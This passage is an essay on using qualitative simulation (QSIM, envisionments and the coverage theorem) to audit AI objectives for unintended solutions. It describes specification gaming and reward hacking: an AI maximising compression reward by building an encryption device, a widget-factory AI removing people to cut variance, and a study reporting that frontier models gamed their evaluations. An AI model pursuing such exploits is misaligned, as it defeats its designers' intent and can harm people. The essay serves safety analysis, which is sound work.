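# Lessons from qualitative simulation for checking whether an AI objective has unintended solutions

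## How an objective can be met in a way nobody intended

Qualitative simulation is a branch of artificial intelligence, begun around 1980, whose programs work out what a system can do from an incomplete description of it. The description names the system's quantities and states which ones raise or lower others, without giving exact numbers. For a tank with an open tap and an open drain, such a program lists three possible outcomes: the water settles below the rim, settles exactly at the rim, or overflows. In *Qualitative Simulation*, Kuipers (2001) says much of the method's value is that this list provably includes every possible behavior, even when the model is incomplete.

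A guarantee of that kind would interest anyone who gives an AI system an objective, which is the criterion its designers tell or train it to score highly on. Objectives often have unintended solutions, which are ways of scoring highly that the designers did not foresee and would reject. A program that lists everything a system can do might reveal, before the AI acts on an objective, that the best way to meet it is a bad one. Such a check is called an audit below.

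In *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advises against trusting designers to find an objective's unintended solutions just by thinking, because advanced agents search larger spaces of solutions than people do. A person who imagines ways to meet an objective and judges the best of them safe has checked only the ones they thought of. A simulator produces its list of behaviors by applying rules to a model, so it doesn't leave one out just because it looks absurd.

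### The designer's options and the AI's options

A compact scheme for the problem comes from Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Write U for the objective and V for the designer's own standard of goodness. A policy π is a way of acting, and E[U | π] is the score on U to expect if the AI follows it. The designer considers some set of policies, Π_N, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected U among them. By the designer's own standard π₁ looks good too, since E[V | π₁] is higher than the V to expect otherwise. Building an AI that maximizes U therefore seems like a fine idea. But the AI searches another set, Π_M. That set contains π₁, and it also contains a policy π₀ that never occurred to the designer, with

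E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁],

while π₀ produces far less V than π₁ or does outright harm.

The designer may reason flawlessly about Π_N and still be wrong to assume that the best policy in Π_N is also the best in Π_M. An unintended solution that scores highest is called an unforeseen maximum, or perverse optimum. An AI can cause trouble without reaching the maximum, so an audit has to examine every policy that scores higher than π₁ under U.

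Arbital's main example is a real proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an AI that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to encode the record in less space. Whenever it finds a shorter encoding, it gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. The AI soon gets no reward from a dark room, because it can already predict it, or from a screen of white noise, because no amount of learning makes that record shorter. The reward comes from data with regularities that the AI has yet to discover, and Schmidhuber concluded that science and art are by-products of this drive. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, is a short piece of code that shortens the record of every falling apple. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral objective for an AI in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

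In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could also score by building a device that encrypts a long run of 1s with a secret key, shows the AI the output, and then reveals the key.

The device has a large advantage under this objective. Before the key appears, n bits of its output look like white noise and take about n bits to store. Afterwards they take only the length of the key plus a short program that regenerates the run, so nearly all n bits count as saved, and no stream of n bits can save more than n. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second. A device that produced output at that rate and released a fresh key every hour would save about 360 million bits an hour for as long as it ran, without doing any science. The AI's boredom with noise would not prevent this, because it turns away only from data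 that seems likely to stay incompressible, and after the first few keys the encrypted stream no longer seems so. In Arbital's symbols, "do art and science" is π₁ and "run the device" is π₀.

The account of this exchange comes from the critic, and the 2008 paper makes more modest claims than the talk as Arbital reports it. In the paper, Schmidhuber presents curiosity as an aid for systems whose goals mostly come from outside, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The example still illustrates the scheme, because the objective is precise enough that anyone can check that π₀ wins.

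Yudkowsky retold the episode in a 2016 talk, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *AI Alignment*, and denied that anyone had been silly. He attributed the problem to the AI searching a larger policy space than the designer can, or even just a different one. Arbital adds a guess that people looking for ways to meet an objective tend to generate options that they already like and that seem normal, so a policy with low V rarely gets into Π_N. If that is right, asking the designers to think harder will produce more options of the same kind.

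Waiting for the bad policy to appear doesn't help much either. During development an AI may have access to only a part of Π_M that excludes π₀, so its good behavior there is weak evidence about what it will do with more options. Penalizing π₀ once someone has noticed it often moves a similar policy to the top of the ranking. Arbital gives these as reasons to expect trouble from the objective itself, and they are also reasons to want to see the whole ranking early.

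### Why the best solution tends to be extreme

An unforeseen maximum could lie anywhere in Π_M. Edge instantiation is the narrower claim that the best solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the solution space, where people find it weird. Yudkowsky illustrates it with researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. The policy that makes the most smiling faces makes each one as small as possible, so it produces tiny molecular smiley faces. Vagueness in the word "smile" might occasionally produce an odd result, but it would not consistently push the result toward the smallest size. The same push toward an extreme appears in the fable of the agent that floods a workshop because someone told it to fill a cauldron.

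Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on Edge.org, explains why an objective can be met in a way nobody intended. When an objective depends on only k of the n variables that a system can affect, optimization "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the solution can be very bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a number of attributes that people want more of, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. The objective increases with some of the attributes and omits at least one. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value in that state. If one were still above its minimum, lowering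 it slightly would free resources, and using them to increase an attribute the objective includes would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers value the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the designers do best with 5 on each, for a total of 20. Optimizing for only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

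Whether leaving something out of an objective does harm can depend on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world with two good features, happiness and beauty, and an objective that counts only happiness. If each feature starts at 3, maximizing happiness lowers the true total from 6 to about 4.25. If each starts at 2, maximizing happiness leads to the same final state but raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. An extreme value is therefore a good reason to examine a solution, but it is not enough to determine whether the designers would reject it.

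Russell's word "often" leaves room for a hopeful thought: perhaps an objective with a modest target avoids the extremes. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* contains a neat reply. Take an AI that runs a widget factory and let its objective be −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Fifteen is an ordinary output. The expected score, however, works out to

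−var(w) − (E[w] − 15)².

Once average output is 15, the second term is zero and the AI can gain only by shrinking the variance. It can do that by adding spare capacity, controlling suppliers, or removing people who might get in the way. So the AI again pushes a quantity to an extreme, this time one that the designer probably never thought of as part of the objective.

An objective can have unintended solutions even when it includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from people's values only in how they trade the attributes off. In the paper's example, a restaurant AI's objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives of this type peak where the AI gives up satisfaction entirely to serve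 more meals. The paper proves that, as long as the attributes have limits, every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the peak of some such objective, even the one of these states that people like least. The theorem shows that bad objectives exist but doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural objectives to do better than the ones in their proofs.

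### Specification gaming in present systems

Unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation both concern where the best policy in some set will lie, while specification gaming refers to behavior already observed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. Such an action may be neither extreme nor the best available. It may not be a surprise either, since the researchers planted the loopholes in the paper's tests themselves. The paper reports that every frontier model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of eight settings.

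The finding matters for the audit question because it shows that real systems sometimes take the unintended route. Whether anyone could have found that route by inspecting the objective beforehand remains open.

### The case for auditing by listing

A small example from Cross and colleagues shows why a full list is attractive. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, so it can leave the tracks in four states. People value these states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. Suppose the AI's criterion matches those values in the first three states but gives the crash a 1.0. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states will pass this criterion, and a strong enough optimizer will choose the crash. Anyone who reads all four states in order of the AI's scores will see that the crash is ranked first.

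A list of four states is easy to read, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches. A qualitative simulator groups cases so that a list stays finite where exact numbers would make it infinite. For example, it treats every water level between empty and the rim as one case. The argument for using such a simulator to audit an objective rests on five premises, which the sections below test.

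1. **The list holds every behavior the model allows.** The overview *QSIM*, named after the simulator that Kuipers published in 1986, extends this guarantee to all behaviors of all the differential equations that fit the model. The name for it here is the coverage guarantee.
2. **The objective can rank the entries.** An entry records that a quantity rises, or that it passes some named level, and U has to give a verdict on that much information.
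3. **Someone can recognize an unintended entry.** The ranking uses U alone, so a person or a second program has to supply the judgment about V.
4. **The top entries can really happen.** A simulator may list spurious behaviors, which no system that fits the model can show, and one of those at the head of the ranking would be a false alarm.
5. **The model allows everything the AI could bring about.** Otherwise there are missed behaviors, which the real system can produce and the list does not contain.

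If all five hold, every policy in Π_M that scores higher than π₁ on U leads to an entry ranked above the intended one. A reader who works down from the top will then find that entry before the AI does.

The first and fifth premises sound alike, but the first is about the model and can be proved, while the fifth is about how well the model fits the world, which no theorem about the simulator can establish. Confusing them makes the method look much stronger than it is. If someone had audited the compression objective with a model containing experiments, artworks and an observer who learns, the list could have been complete and still have omitted the encryption device, because the model didn't include one. The person who writes the model is often the same person who drew up Π_N, and has the same blind spots. Listing is most likely to reveal a bad solution when that solution combines parts that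 the designer included but never thought of putting together.

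## How qualitative simulation lists the possible behaviors of a system

A simulator starts from a model called a qualitative differential equation, or QDE, and derives the list of possible behaviors that an audit would rank. An ordinary differential equation gives an exact formula for how fast each quantity changes. A QDE keeps the structure of such an equation but leaves out most of the numbers and formulas. Kuipers illustrates this with a U-tube, an example small enough to simulate by hand, in which a thin channel connects two water tanks, A and B. Tank A starts full and tank B starts empty.

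### What the model contains

Each variable in a QDE is a quantity that changes smoothly over time, such as the amount of water in tank A. Named values that matter for behavior, called landmarks, divide up its range. The positive landmarks for tank A's water are AMAX (the tank's capacity) and infinity, and the program needs only their order. At any moment a variable is either at a landmark or between two neighboring ones, and it is rising, steady or falling. For example, "between 32°F and 212°F, rising" describes water heating in a kettle at both 40°F and 200°F. A qualitative state gives such a description for every variable at once.

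Qualitative simulation treats time similarly. A new time-point occurs whenever a variable's description changes, and every description stays the same between time-points. A behavior therefore alternates between time-points and the intervals between them, so a few states can cover hours of real motion.

Constraints connect the variables. QSIM has seven basic types:

| Constraint | What must hold at every moment |
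|---|---|
| add(x, y, z) | x + y = z |
| mult(x, y, z) | x · y = z |
| minus(x, y) | y = −x |
| d/dt(x, y) | y is the rate of change of x |
| constant(x) | x does not change |
| M+(x, y) | y = f(x) for some unknown rising function f |
| M−(x, y) | y = f(x) for some unknown falling function f |

The constraints M+ and M− let a modeler relate two quantities without specifying the exact function. More water in a tank means more pressure at the bottom, so M+(amount, pressure) is true whatever the tank's shape. It means that the two quantities rise and fall together, not that either rises over time. The modeler can also add pairs of values known to occur together, such as zero water and zero pressure.

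In his 1986 paper on QSIM, Kuipers shows how to turn an ordinary equation into constraints of this kind. Take

u″ − u′ + arctan(ku) = 0.

The equation u″ + arctan(ku) = u′ can be split into smaller equations by naming its parts: f₁ = u′, f₂ = f₁′, f₃ = ku and f₄ = arctan f₃, so that f₂ + f₄ = f₁. Each small equation corresponds to one constraint in a qualitative differential equation (QDE). The arctangent becomes M+(f₃, f₄), which requires only that f₄ rise as f₃ rises. Any solution of the original equation satisfies the constraints, provided that it does not change direction infinitely often in a finite time. The same is true when any other rising function replaces the arctangent, so one QDE can cover infinitely many ordinary differential equations.

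For the U-tube, write a and b for the amounts of water in the two tanks, p and q for the pressures at the bottom of A and B, d for the pressure difference, f for the flow from A to B, and T for the total. The model then has these parts:

- p rises with a, and q rises with b. An empty tank has zero pressure.
- d + q = p.
- f rises with d and is zero when d is zero.
- b changes at the rate f, and a changes at the rate −f.
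- a + b = T, and T is constant.

A QDE can also have transition rules, which switch to another model when the system enters a different operating region. If b is still rising when it reaches BMAX, the capacity of tank B, the tank bursts and the constraints above no longer apply. A similar rule covers an overflow of tank A.

### How a single variable can change

QSIM computes a behavior one state at a time. For each variable it consults a fixed table of sixteen rules for what can come next. Here are eight of them, with L and M standing for neighboring landmarks and L below M:

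| Step | Description now | Possible next description |
|---|---|---|
| Moment to stretch | at L, rising | between L and M, rising |
| Moment to stretch | at L, steady | at L, steady |
| Moment to stretch | at L, steady | just above L, rising |
| Moment to stretch | at L, steady | just below L, falling |
| Stretch to moment | between L and M, rising | at M, rising |
| Stretch to moment | between L and M, rising | at M, steady |
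| Stretch to moment | between L and M, rising | still between L and M, rising |
| Stretch to moment | between L and M, rising | steady at a new landmark between L and M |

Five of the remaining rules are mirror images for falling values, and in the other three the description stays the same.

Two theorems of calculus justify the table. By the Intermediate Value Theorem, a continuous quantity that moves from one value to another must pass through every value in between. Water in tank B must therefore be at BMAX at some moment if it goes from below BMAX to above it. QSIM assumes that rates of change are continuous too, so a rising quantity must be steady for at least a moment before it starts to fall. The Mean Value Theorem implies that a quantity that rises throughout a stretch of time ends higher than it began, so a variable that is rising as it leaves L must next be above L.

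A variable that is steady at a landmark can then rise, fall or stay steady, because QSIM does not record whether its rate of change is rising or falling. The other constraints often determine which of these happens. The rule about new landmarks lets the program find values that nobody named in advance, such as the greatest height of a thrown ball.

### From single variables to whole states

The table treats each variable alone, so most combinations of its options make no sense together. QSIM removes them in stages:

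1. **Generate.** Look up every possible next description for each variable. There are never more than four.
2. **Test each constraint.** Form all pairs or triples of options for the variables in a constraint, and delete those that violate it.
3. **Compare neighbors.** Two constraints are neighbors if they share a variable. If one of them has a pair or triple that gives the shared variable an option the other has already excluded, delete it.
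4. **Assemble.** Build every complete state that agrees with what remains.
5. **Filter.** Examine each new state, and the whole behavior that leads to it, for contradictions that the earlier steps cannot detect.

Deleting options early saves a great deal of work. One of Kuipers's examples, a physiological model, has 16 variables. Four options for each would give more than four billion combinations, but QSIM creates at most 64 separate options before it starts deleting. The whole simulation took about a second on a 1980s computer. The comparison of neighbors comes from an algorithm David Waltz developed to interpret the edges in a picture of a scene.

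Kuipers demonstrates one round on a ball just thrown upward. Its height is rising, its upward velocity is positive and falling, and its acceleration is constant and negative. If we ignore infinite heights, the height can either still be rising at the next time-point or be steady at a new landmark. The velocity has four possibilities: steady at zero, at zero but still falling, positive and still falling, or steady at a new positive landmark. The acceleration can only stay the same.

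The options for height and velocity combine into eight pairs. Velocity is the rate of change of height, so the height must be rising if the velocity is positive and steady if the velocity is zero. This rules out four pairs. The constraint between velocity and acceleration requires the velocity to be falling, which rules out both options in which it is steady. QSIM compares the two constraints and deletes the two height–velocity pairs that depend on those options.

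Two combinations remain. QSIM discards one because it repeats the current state. In the other, the height is steady at a new landmark while the velocity passes through zero. QSIM therefore predicts that the ball reaches a highest point, without using numbers for its speed or for gravity.

The filters in step 5 also end a behavior when every variable is steady, when some variable reaches infinity, or when a state exactly repeats an earlier one and so closes a cycle. Infinity counts as a landmark for time as well, so the program can treat a gradual approach to equilibrium as an arrival at infinite time. Other filters check a whole behavior against general laws such as the conservation of energy, but the list can still contain spurious behaviors that they miss. The coverage guarantee depends on QSIM generating every option the rules allow and deleting only contradictions.

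### The three behaviors of the U-tube

At the start, a is at AMAX and b is at 0. Tank A has pressure and tank B has none, so the pressure difference d and the flow f from A to B are both positive. As water flows, a falls and b rises. The pressures follow the amounts, so d shrinks, which weakens the flow. The only possible next state has a between 0 and AMAX and falling, b between 0 and BMAX and rising, and f positive and falling.

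The next step is where the behaviors diverge. Each of the three variables has four options:

| Variable | Options at the next time-point |
|---|---|
| a | 0 and steady; 0 and falling; still between 0 and AMAX, falling; steady at a new landmark |
| b | BMAX and steady; BMAX and rising; still between 0 and BMAX, rising; steady at a new landmark |
| f | 0 and steady; 0 and falling; still positive and falling; steady at a new positive landmark |

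That makes 64 combinations. A person working by hand can cut them down without listing the options for the other variables.

The flow f determines how the amounts a and b change. If f is positive, a must be falling and b must be rising. If f is zero, both must be steady. This leaves 16 combinations. The amounts also determine how f changes. When they are steady, the pressures and the flow are steady too, so f cannot be zero and still falling. When a is falling and b is rising, the pressure difference falls and f falls with it, so f cannot be steady at a positive value. This leaves eight combinations.

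Half of these have tank A empty, which is impossible. Tank B contains water in every option, so if A were empty, B would have the higher pressure and water would already be running back. Of the four combinations left, one merely repeats the present state. The other three are the outcomes that Kuipers's program lists:

- **Both tanks partly full.** The flow is zero, and a and b are steady at new landmarks below the tanks' capacities.
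- **Tank B exactly full.** The flow is zero, a is steady at a new landmark, and b is steady at BMAX.
- **Tank B bursts.** The amount b is at BMAX and still rising, and water is still flowing in.

In the first two outcomes, every variable is steady, so the behavior ends. In the third, the transition rule switches the simulation to a new model where tank B no longer pushes back against the flow. Tank A then drains until it is empty.

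### Why missing numbers produce several behaviors

A real U-tube does only one of these things. Suppose tank A starts with 100 liters, tank B starts empty, and both have straight sides and the same floor area. The water would settle at 50 liters in each, so a 60-liter tank B ends up partly full, a 50-liter one ends up exactly full, and a 40-liter one bursts. If tank B instead had three times the floor area of tank A, 75 liters would settle in B, and even a 60-liter tank would burst.

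All these systems fit the same QDE, which does not specify how AMAX compares with BMAX and represents the pressures only as unknown increasing functions. The program cannot rule out any of the three outcomes, because each occurs in some U-tube that fits this description. The list also does not rank the outcomes by likelihood. It includes "exactly full" alongside the others, even though that outcome requires an exact coincidence of sizes.

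In many cases, the model does not determine the order of two events. *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (de Jong, 2004), a review of the field, explains the three outcomes of a single tank with a tap and a drain this way. The net flow is falling toward zero while the water is rising toward the rim, and the model does not determine which gets there first or whether they arrive together. The number of possible orders can grow quickly. Kuipers gives the example of three positive, rising variables, each the rate of change of the one before. Each may or may not reach its next landmark at the next time-point, so there are eight possible next states. A chain of p such variables has 2ᵖ possible next states.

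Even rough numbers can shorten the list of possible behaviors. For a single tank, Kuipers specified a capacity between 80 and 100, an inflow between 4 and 8, and upper and lower curves for the unknown outflow function. Two of the three behaviors then led to contradictions, leaving only equilibrium below the rim.

A list can also be shorter because the model contains less. If we remove BMAX and its transition rule from the U-tube model, the same procedure finds only one behavior, in which both tanks settle partly full. Kuipers's 1986 version of the example, where someone adds water to one side of a U-tube already in equilibrium, also has a single outcome, and its constraints don't include a capacity for either tank. A short list is therefore not necessarily reassuring in an audit, because it may mean either that the modeler knew a lot about the system or that nobody thought to include the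 point at which a tank bursts.

### Behavior trees and envisionments

QSIM builds a tree of qualitative states. It begins with one starting state, or a few if the initial description is incomplete, and adds the possible successors of each state. Each path from the root to a leaf is one behavior. An envisionment is instead a graph of all the qualitative states a model allows and every possible transition between them. The graph can contain loops, and a behavior is a path through it.

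In *QPE*, a paper on his simulator of the same name, the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus distinguishes two kinds of envisionment. An attainable envisionment contains all the states that the system can reach from one given starting state. A total envisionment combines the attainable envisionments from every possible starting state. If the U-tube starts with tank A full and tank B empty, water never runs into A, so the attainable envisionment does not include an overflow of A. The total envisionment does, because it also covers starts in which B has the higher pressure and A is nearly full. Forbus points out that a program needs the total envisionment when the starting state is unknown, as when it interprets measurements. Someone auditing an AI's objective would also need it if they couldn't tell what situation the AI would start from.

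A program can generate all states in advance only if the set of landmarks is fixed. QSIM adds landmarks as it goes, so its tree may grow forever, but it can make distinctions that a fixed set misses. Kuipers's example is a weight on a spring whose position and velocity are recorded only as positive, zero or negative. Swings that shrink, stay the same size or grow then all appear as the same loop of states. QSIM can make the peak of one swing a landmark and check whether the next peak is higher or lower. Checking an objective that rewarded larger swings would require that distinction, because without it the best-scoring and worst-scoring behaviors would look the same.

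### Where the model comes from

Qualitative simulation grew out of programs meant to solve textbook physics problems. *Qualitative Physics*, Forbus's history of the field, explains that equations alone were not enough for most of these problems. In a typical one, the program had to find how fast a cable was moving as it pulled in a barge that was "approaching the dock." To set up the equations, the program had to work out that the distance to the dock runs along the water.

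Johan de Kleer's program NEWTON, from the late 1970s, worked on problems about a small mass sliding on a track. It first built an envisionment, a description of the mass's possible behaviors. If someone asked whether the mass could fly off a certain segment while moving to the right, NEWTON could answer no if no behavior in the envisionment matched. It used algebra only for questions that the envisionment could not settle.

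Three approaches developed in the 1980s differ a good deal in how much of the model a person has to write. De Kleer and John Seely Brown, both at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, built a program called ENVISION. *Foundations of Envisioning* (de Kleer and Brown, 1982) reports that it could analyze thermal, fluid, electrical and mechanical devices. The user describes a device's components, how they connect, the outside forces on the device, and any boundary conditions. A library supplies a general model of each type of component.

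These component models consist of confluences, which are equations about signs. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, give the example of a valve:

∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0.

Here P is the pressure across the valve, A is the open area, Q is the flow, and ∂ marks whether each is increasing, constant or decreasing. If the area increases while the flow stays constant, the pressure must fall.

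Brown and de Kleer also require that the model of a part in such a library not assume that the whole device works as intended. They call this rule "no function in structure." Their example is a light switch. "If the switch is on, current flows" describes the switches in most offices, but it is false when a second switch on the same wire is off. The correct model also requires a source of current. They concede that no description of a device is free of assumptions, so they ask modelers to assume only what holds for a whole class of devices. The rule is useful for audits. If the model of an AI's surroundings assumes that a safety monitor stops every dangerous action, the resulting list cannot contain a behavior in which the monitor fails.

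Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, observes that de Kleer's earlier analysis of small changes could establish that the water in a kettle on a lit stove would get hotter, but not that it would boil. To address this, Forbus added ordered comparison points, such as the boiling point, and made processes the source of all change. For example, heat flows when temperatures differ, and boiling starts when a liquid reaches its boiling point. A program for this theory, such as QPE, takes a domain model, which describes objects and processes in general terms, and a scenario, which may specify only a can of water, a stove, and a path for heat between them. The program then works out which processes can occur and writes the equations itself.

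To list the possible behaviors, the program has to assume that the processes it has found are the only ones. Forbus illustrates this with a container that has two pipes, each of which can carry water in or out. Water cannot run both ways through one pipe at once, so the program finds nine combinations: no flow at all, four with a single flow, and four with a flow in each pipe. When both pipes carry water in, the level rises. When one carries water in and the other carries it out, the level can rise, fall or stay constant, and the program has to consider all three. If the container also had a leak that the model left out, some of these conclusions would be wrong.

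Kuipers came to qualitative simulation through medicine, where doctors make useful predictions about patients without exact values for most of what is happening in the body. *Commonsense Reasoning about Causality* (Kuipers 1984) describes ENV, a forerunner of QSIM that he designed after studying how a physician explained an unusual case of kidney disease. QSIM ran 30 to 60 times faster than ENV on a range of examples. Users of QSIM have to supply the equations themselves. Forbus, whose own program did much more of the modeling, called QSIM "simple, small, and fast" but complained that it provided very little.

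The approaches also differ in how strong their basic relations are. As Forbus explains in *Qualitative Reasoning* (1996), M+(force, acceleration) means that force depends on acceleration and on nothing else. His own theory has a weaker relation, the qualitative proportionality, which allows for other influences such as mass. A modeler can therefore add influences one at a time, but the program can determine how the force will change only under the assumption that none are missing.

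According to de Jong, QSIM became the most widely used of the three methods. Its precise connection to ordinary differential equations made it possible to prove what its results guarantee, so most of the theorems that matter for an audit are about QSIM. But QSIM relies on ready-made equations, which is a disadvantage for finding solutions that nobody thought of. A program with a library can add boiling to a scenario whose author mentioned only water and a stove, if the library already includes boiling.

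## What a full list of behaviors proves

Kuipers proved in 1986 that QSIM's tree contains a matching behavior for every solution of every ordinary differential equation that fits the model. This result, the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem, is the central theorem about QSIM. An auditor would rely on it to conclude that a bad outcome missing from the list cannot happen in any system the model describes.

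### The coverage guarantee

*Proving properties of continuous systems* (Shults and Kuipers, 1997) defines "matching." The theorem states that for any solution of any equation that fits the QDE and the starting state, the tree contains a matching path. A path matches a solution if we can choose a series of times t₀ < t₁ < t₂ … and a real number for each landmark, with the numbers in the same order as the landmarks, so that the solution agrees with the path. This means that at each of those times, and throughout each interval between them, every variable has the value and direction of change recorded on the path.

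Their example is a weight on a frictionless spring that obeys x″ = −x. One solution is x = sin t, which swings between −1 and 1. The QDE replaces −x with an unknown decreasing function of x and adds one landmark, X*, above zero. QSIM lists three behaviors, in which the swing stops short of X*, just reaches it, or goes past it. If X* stands for 1/2, the sine wave matches the behavior that goes past X*. The weight is at zero and rising when t = 0, at X* and rising when t = π/6, and momentarily steady beyond X* when t = π/2. If X* stood for 2, the same wave would match the behavior that stops short.

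According to Kuipers, the theorem follows from two features of QSIM: it generates all possible successor values, and it deletes states and behaviors only after proving them inconsistent. Suppose that a solution matches a path up to some state. QSIM's table contains every next step that calculus allows for each variable, so the true next description of each variable is among the options. QSIM then deletes the combinations that violate a constraint. The solution satisfies every constraint at every moment, so its combination survives. The later filters, such as the one for conservation of energy, also remove only behaviors that no system fitting the model could have. The matching path therefore gains another state, and the same argument applies to the state after that.

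Researchers use conflicting names for this property. Shults and Kuipers call it "soundness," as most of the field does. Kuipers also calls QSIM's output a "provably complete" set of behaviors, meaning the same thing. DeCoste (1994), in *Goal-Directed Qualitative Reasoning with Partial States*, uses "completeness" for coverage and "unsoundness" for the presence of spurious behaviors. The name "coverage guarantee" avoids the confusion.

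The theorem applies only to a closed tree, in which every behavior has come to rest, entered a cycle or left the model's operating region. If QSIM runs out of memory before the tree closes, the part it has built may be missing a real behavior. Some trees never close because QSIM keeps adding landmarks, which can happen with a spring whose swings shrink through friction.

Shults and Kuipers point out that every model has a finite, closed tree if the program adds no landmarks and accepts looser matches between states. But such a tree doesn't distinguish growing swings from shrinking ones, so an auditor who needs that distinction may have to use a more detailed list that the theorem doesn't cover.

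### What can be inferred from the list

Let R be the set of behaviors of all the systems that fit the model, and let L be the set of behaviors on the list. The coverage guarantee is that R ⊆ L, so if no behavior in L contains a certain failure, none in R does either. A behavior in L that does contain the failure may lie outside R, in which case it is spurious.

Yılmaz and Say (2006) explain in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* that when the predictions for a design include no catastrophic failure, the designer has a proof that the modeled system will not fail that way. If they do include one, the design may still be fine. Similarly, in diagnosis, if a machine's observed behavior matches nothing on the list, the model is certainly wrong for that machine, but a match doesn't show that the model is right.

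None of the three behaviors listed for the U-tube has tank A overflowing, so tank A cannot overflow in any U-tube that fits the model and the starting state. The list does include tank B bursting, which happens with the 40-liter tank B but not with the 60-liter one of the same shape. So even a genuine entry may describe a system that fits the model but isn't the one an auditor cares about.

If an audit's list has no bad entries, that proves no bad behavior is possible in anything the model covers, but a bad entry may be spurious and has to be investigated. DeCoste considers this imbalance acceptable for most purposes. People who monitor a plant would rather get a false alarm than miss a real fault, and designers can usually discard a spurious behavior when they verify it later. The amount of extra work depends on the number of false alarms, which the theorem doesn't limit.

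### Checking the list by program

A person can read the three behaviors of the U-tube, but searching a tree with thousands of branches takes a program. Shults and Kuipers wrote one, TL, which takes a QSIM tree and a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. These statements combine facts about single states with words such as "always," "eventually" and "until." They can also begin with "necessarily," which means along every path, or "possibly," which means along at least one.

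The paper's main theorem combines this search with the coverage guarantee. If the tree is closed and a "necessarily" statement is true of it, the statement is true of every real solution, because every real solution matches some path in the tree. The argument fails for "possibly" statements, because the only path that makes such a statement true might be spurious. An auditor should therefore ask whether the system necessarily avoids a failure at all times. A "yes" proves that it does, but a "no" is inconclusive because the path containing the failure might be spurious.

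In TL, "eventually" includes events that the system only approaches as time goes to infinity, so "the reactor necessarily cools down eventually" could be true of a reactor that never fully cools. A user who needs the event to happen in finite time has to include that in the statement.

Shults and Kuipers demonstrate TL on three billiard balls, A, B and C, moving at constant speeds. Given no numbers, QSIM produces a closed tree of 55 behaviors, which differ in the order in which balls collide, pass each other's positions or travel off to infinity. If A and B move at 2 units per second and C at between 1.5 and 3.5, only three behaviors remain: C passes ahead of B, passes behind B, or hits it. TL then proves that any collision between B and C happens after exactly half a second. It also proves that A and C never collide, because B blocks C in the one case where C might have reached A.

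In this example TL can also establish that B and C possibly collide, because the tree contains no spurious behaviors. That condition needs a separate check, for example finding an actual solution for every path by mathematics or numerical simulation. The 40-liter tank provides one in which tank B bursts. Even then, we know only that a "possibly" statement holds for at least one system that fits the model.

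A more practical proof comes from Kuipers and Åström (1994), in *The Composition and Validation of Heterogeneous Control Laws*, who verified a controller for a water tank. Water enters at a rate q, and the controller sets the open area u of the drain. The amount of water x obeys

dx/dt = q − u · p(x),

where p is a rising function whose exact form the designer doesn't know. The controller uses one rule when the level is low, another when it is normal and a third when it is high. Near the boundaries it takes a weighted average of two rules. Only the normal rule applies between the landmarks b and c, and the designers want the water to settle there.

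They simulated each rule separately over the range where it has any influence, and a program checked the requirements against each tree:

| Rule | Drain | Behaviors listed | What the program confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | closed | 3 | Below b, the level always rises. It eventually gets between b and c. |
| Normal | opens wider as the level rises | 34 | The level rises below b and falls above c. It eventually settles at a stable point between them. |
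| High | fully open | 21 | Above c, the level always falls. It eventually gets between b and c. |

Wherever two rules overlap, they move the water level in the same direction, so any weighted average of them does too. The combined controller must therefore bring the level to a stable point between b and c. This holds for a tank of any shape and for any smooth weights that respect the boundaries.

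The proof needs two conditions on the inflow. It must lie between the rates that would hold the level steady at b and at c under the normal rule, and it must be less than the fully open drain can carry away at level c. Without such conditions, the tree did not satisfy the requirements. This alerted the designers that something was missing, but they had to work out the conditions themselves. Kuipers and Åström say that the simulation and the checking were automatic, while people wrote the requirements and combined the three results into one guarantee. An audit would depend on people for the same steps, and a wrongly written requirement could pass unnoticed.

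### A program that found an equilibrium

So far the list has served to check properties that someone had already thought of. Ideally, an audit would also turn up something new. *Getting the Envisionment Right*, a short 1982 conference paper by Kuipers, contains a small precedent. It describes a closed container of gas that takes in heat from a hot source and loses heat to cooler air. The program is told only that the gas starts at a temperature between those of the source and the air.

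Heat therefore flows in and out, but the program can't determine which flow is larger, so it considers three cases. The gas is warming in one and cooling in another. In the third, the flows are equal and every quantity is steady. The program names the temperature at which this happens Tₑ, a value that wasn't in the original model.

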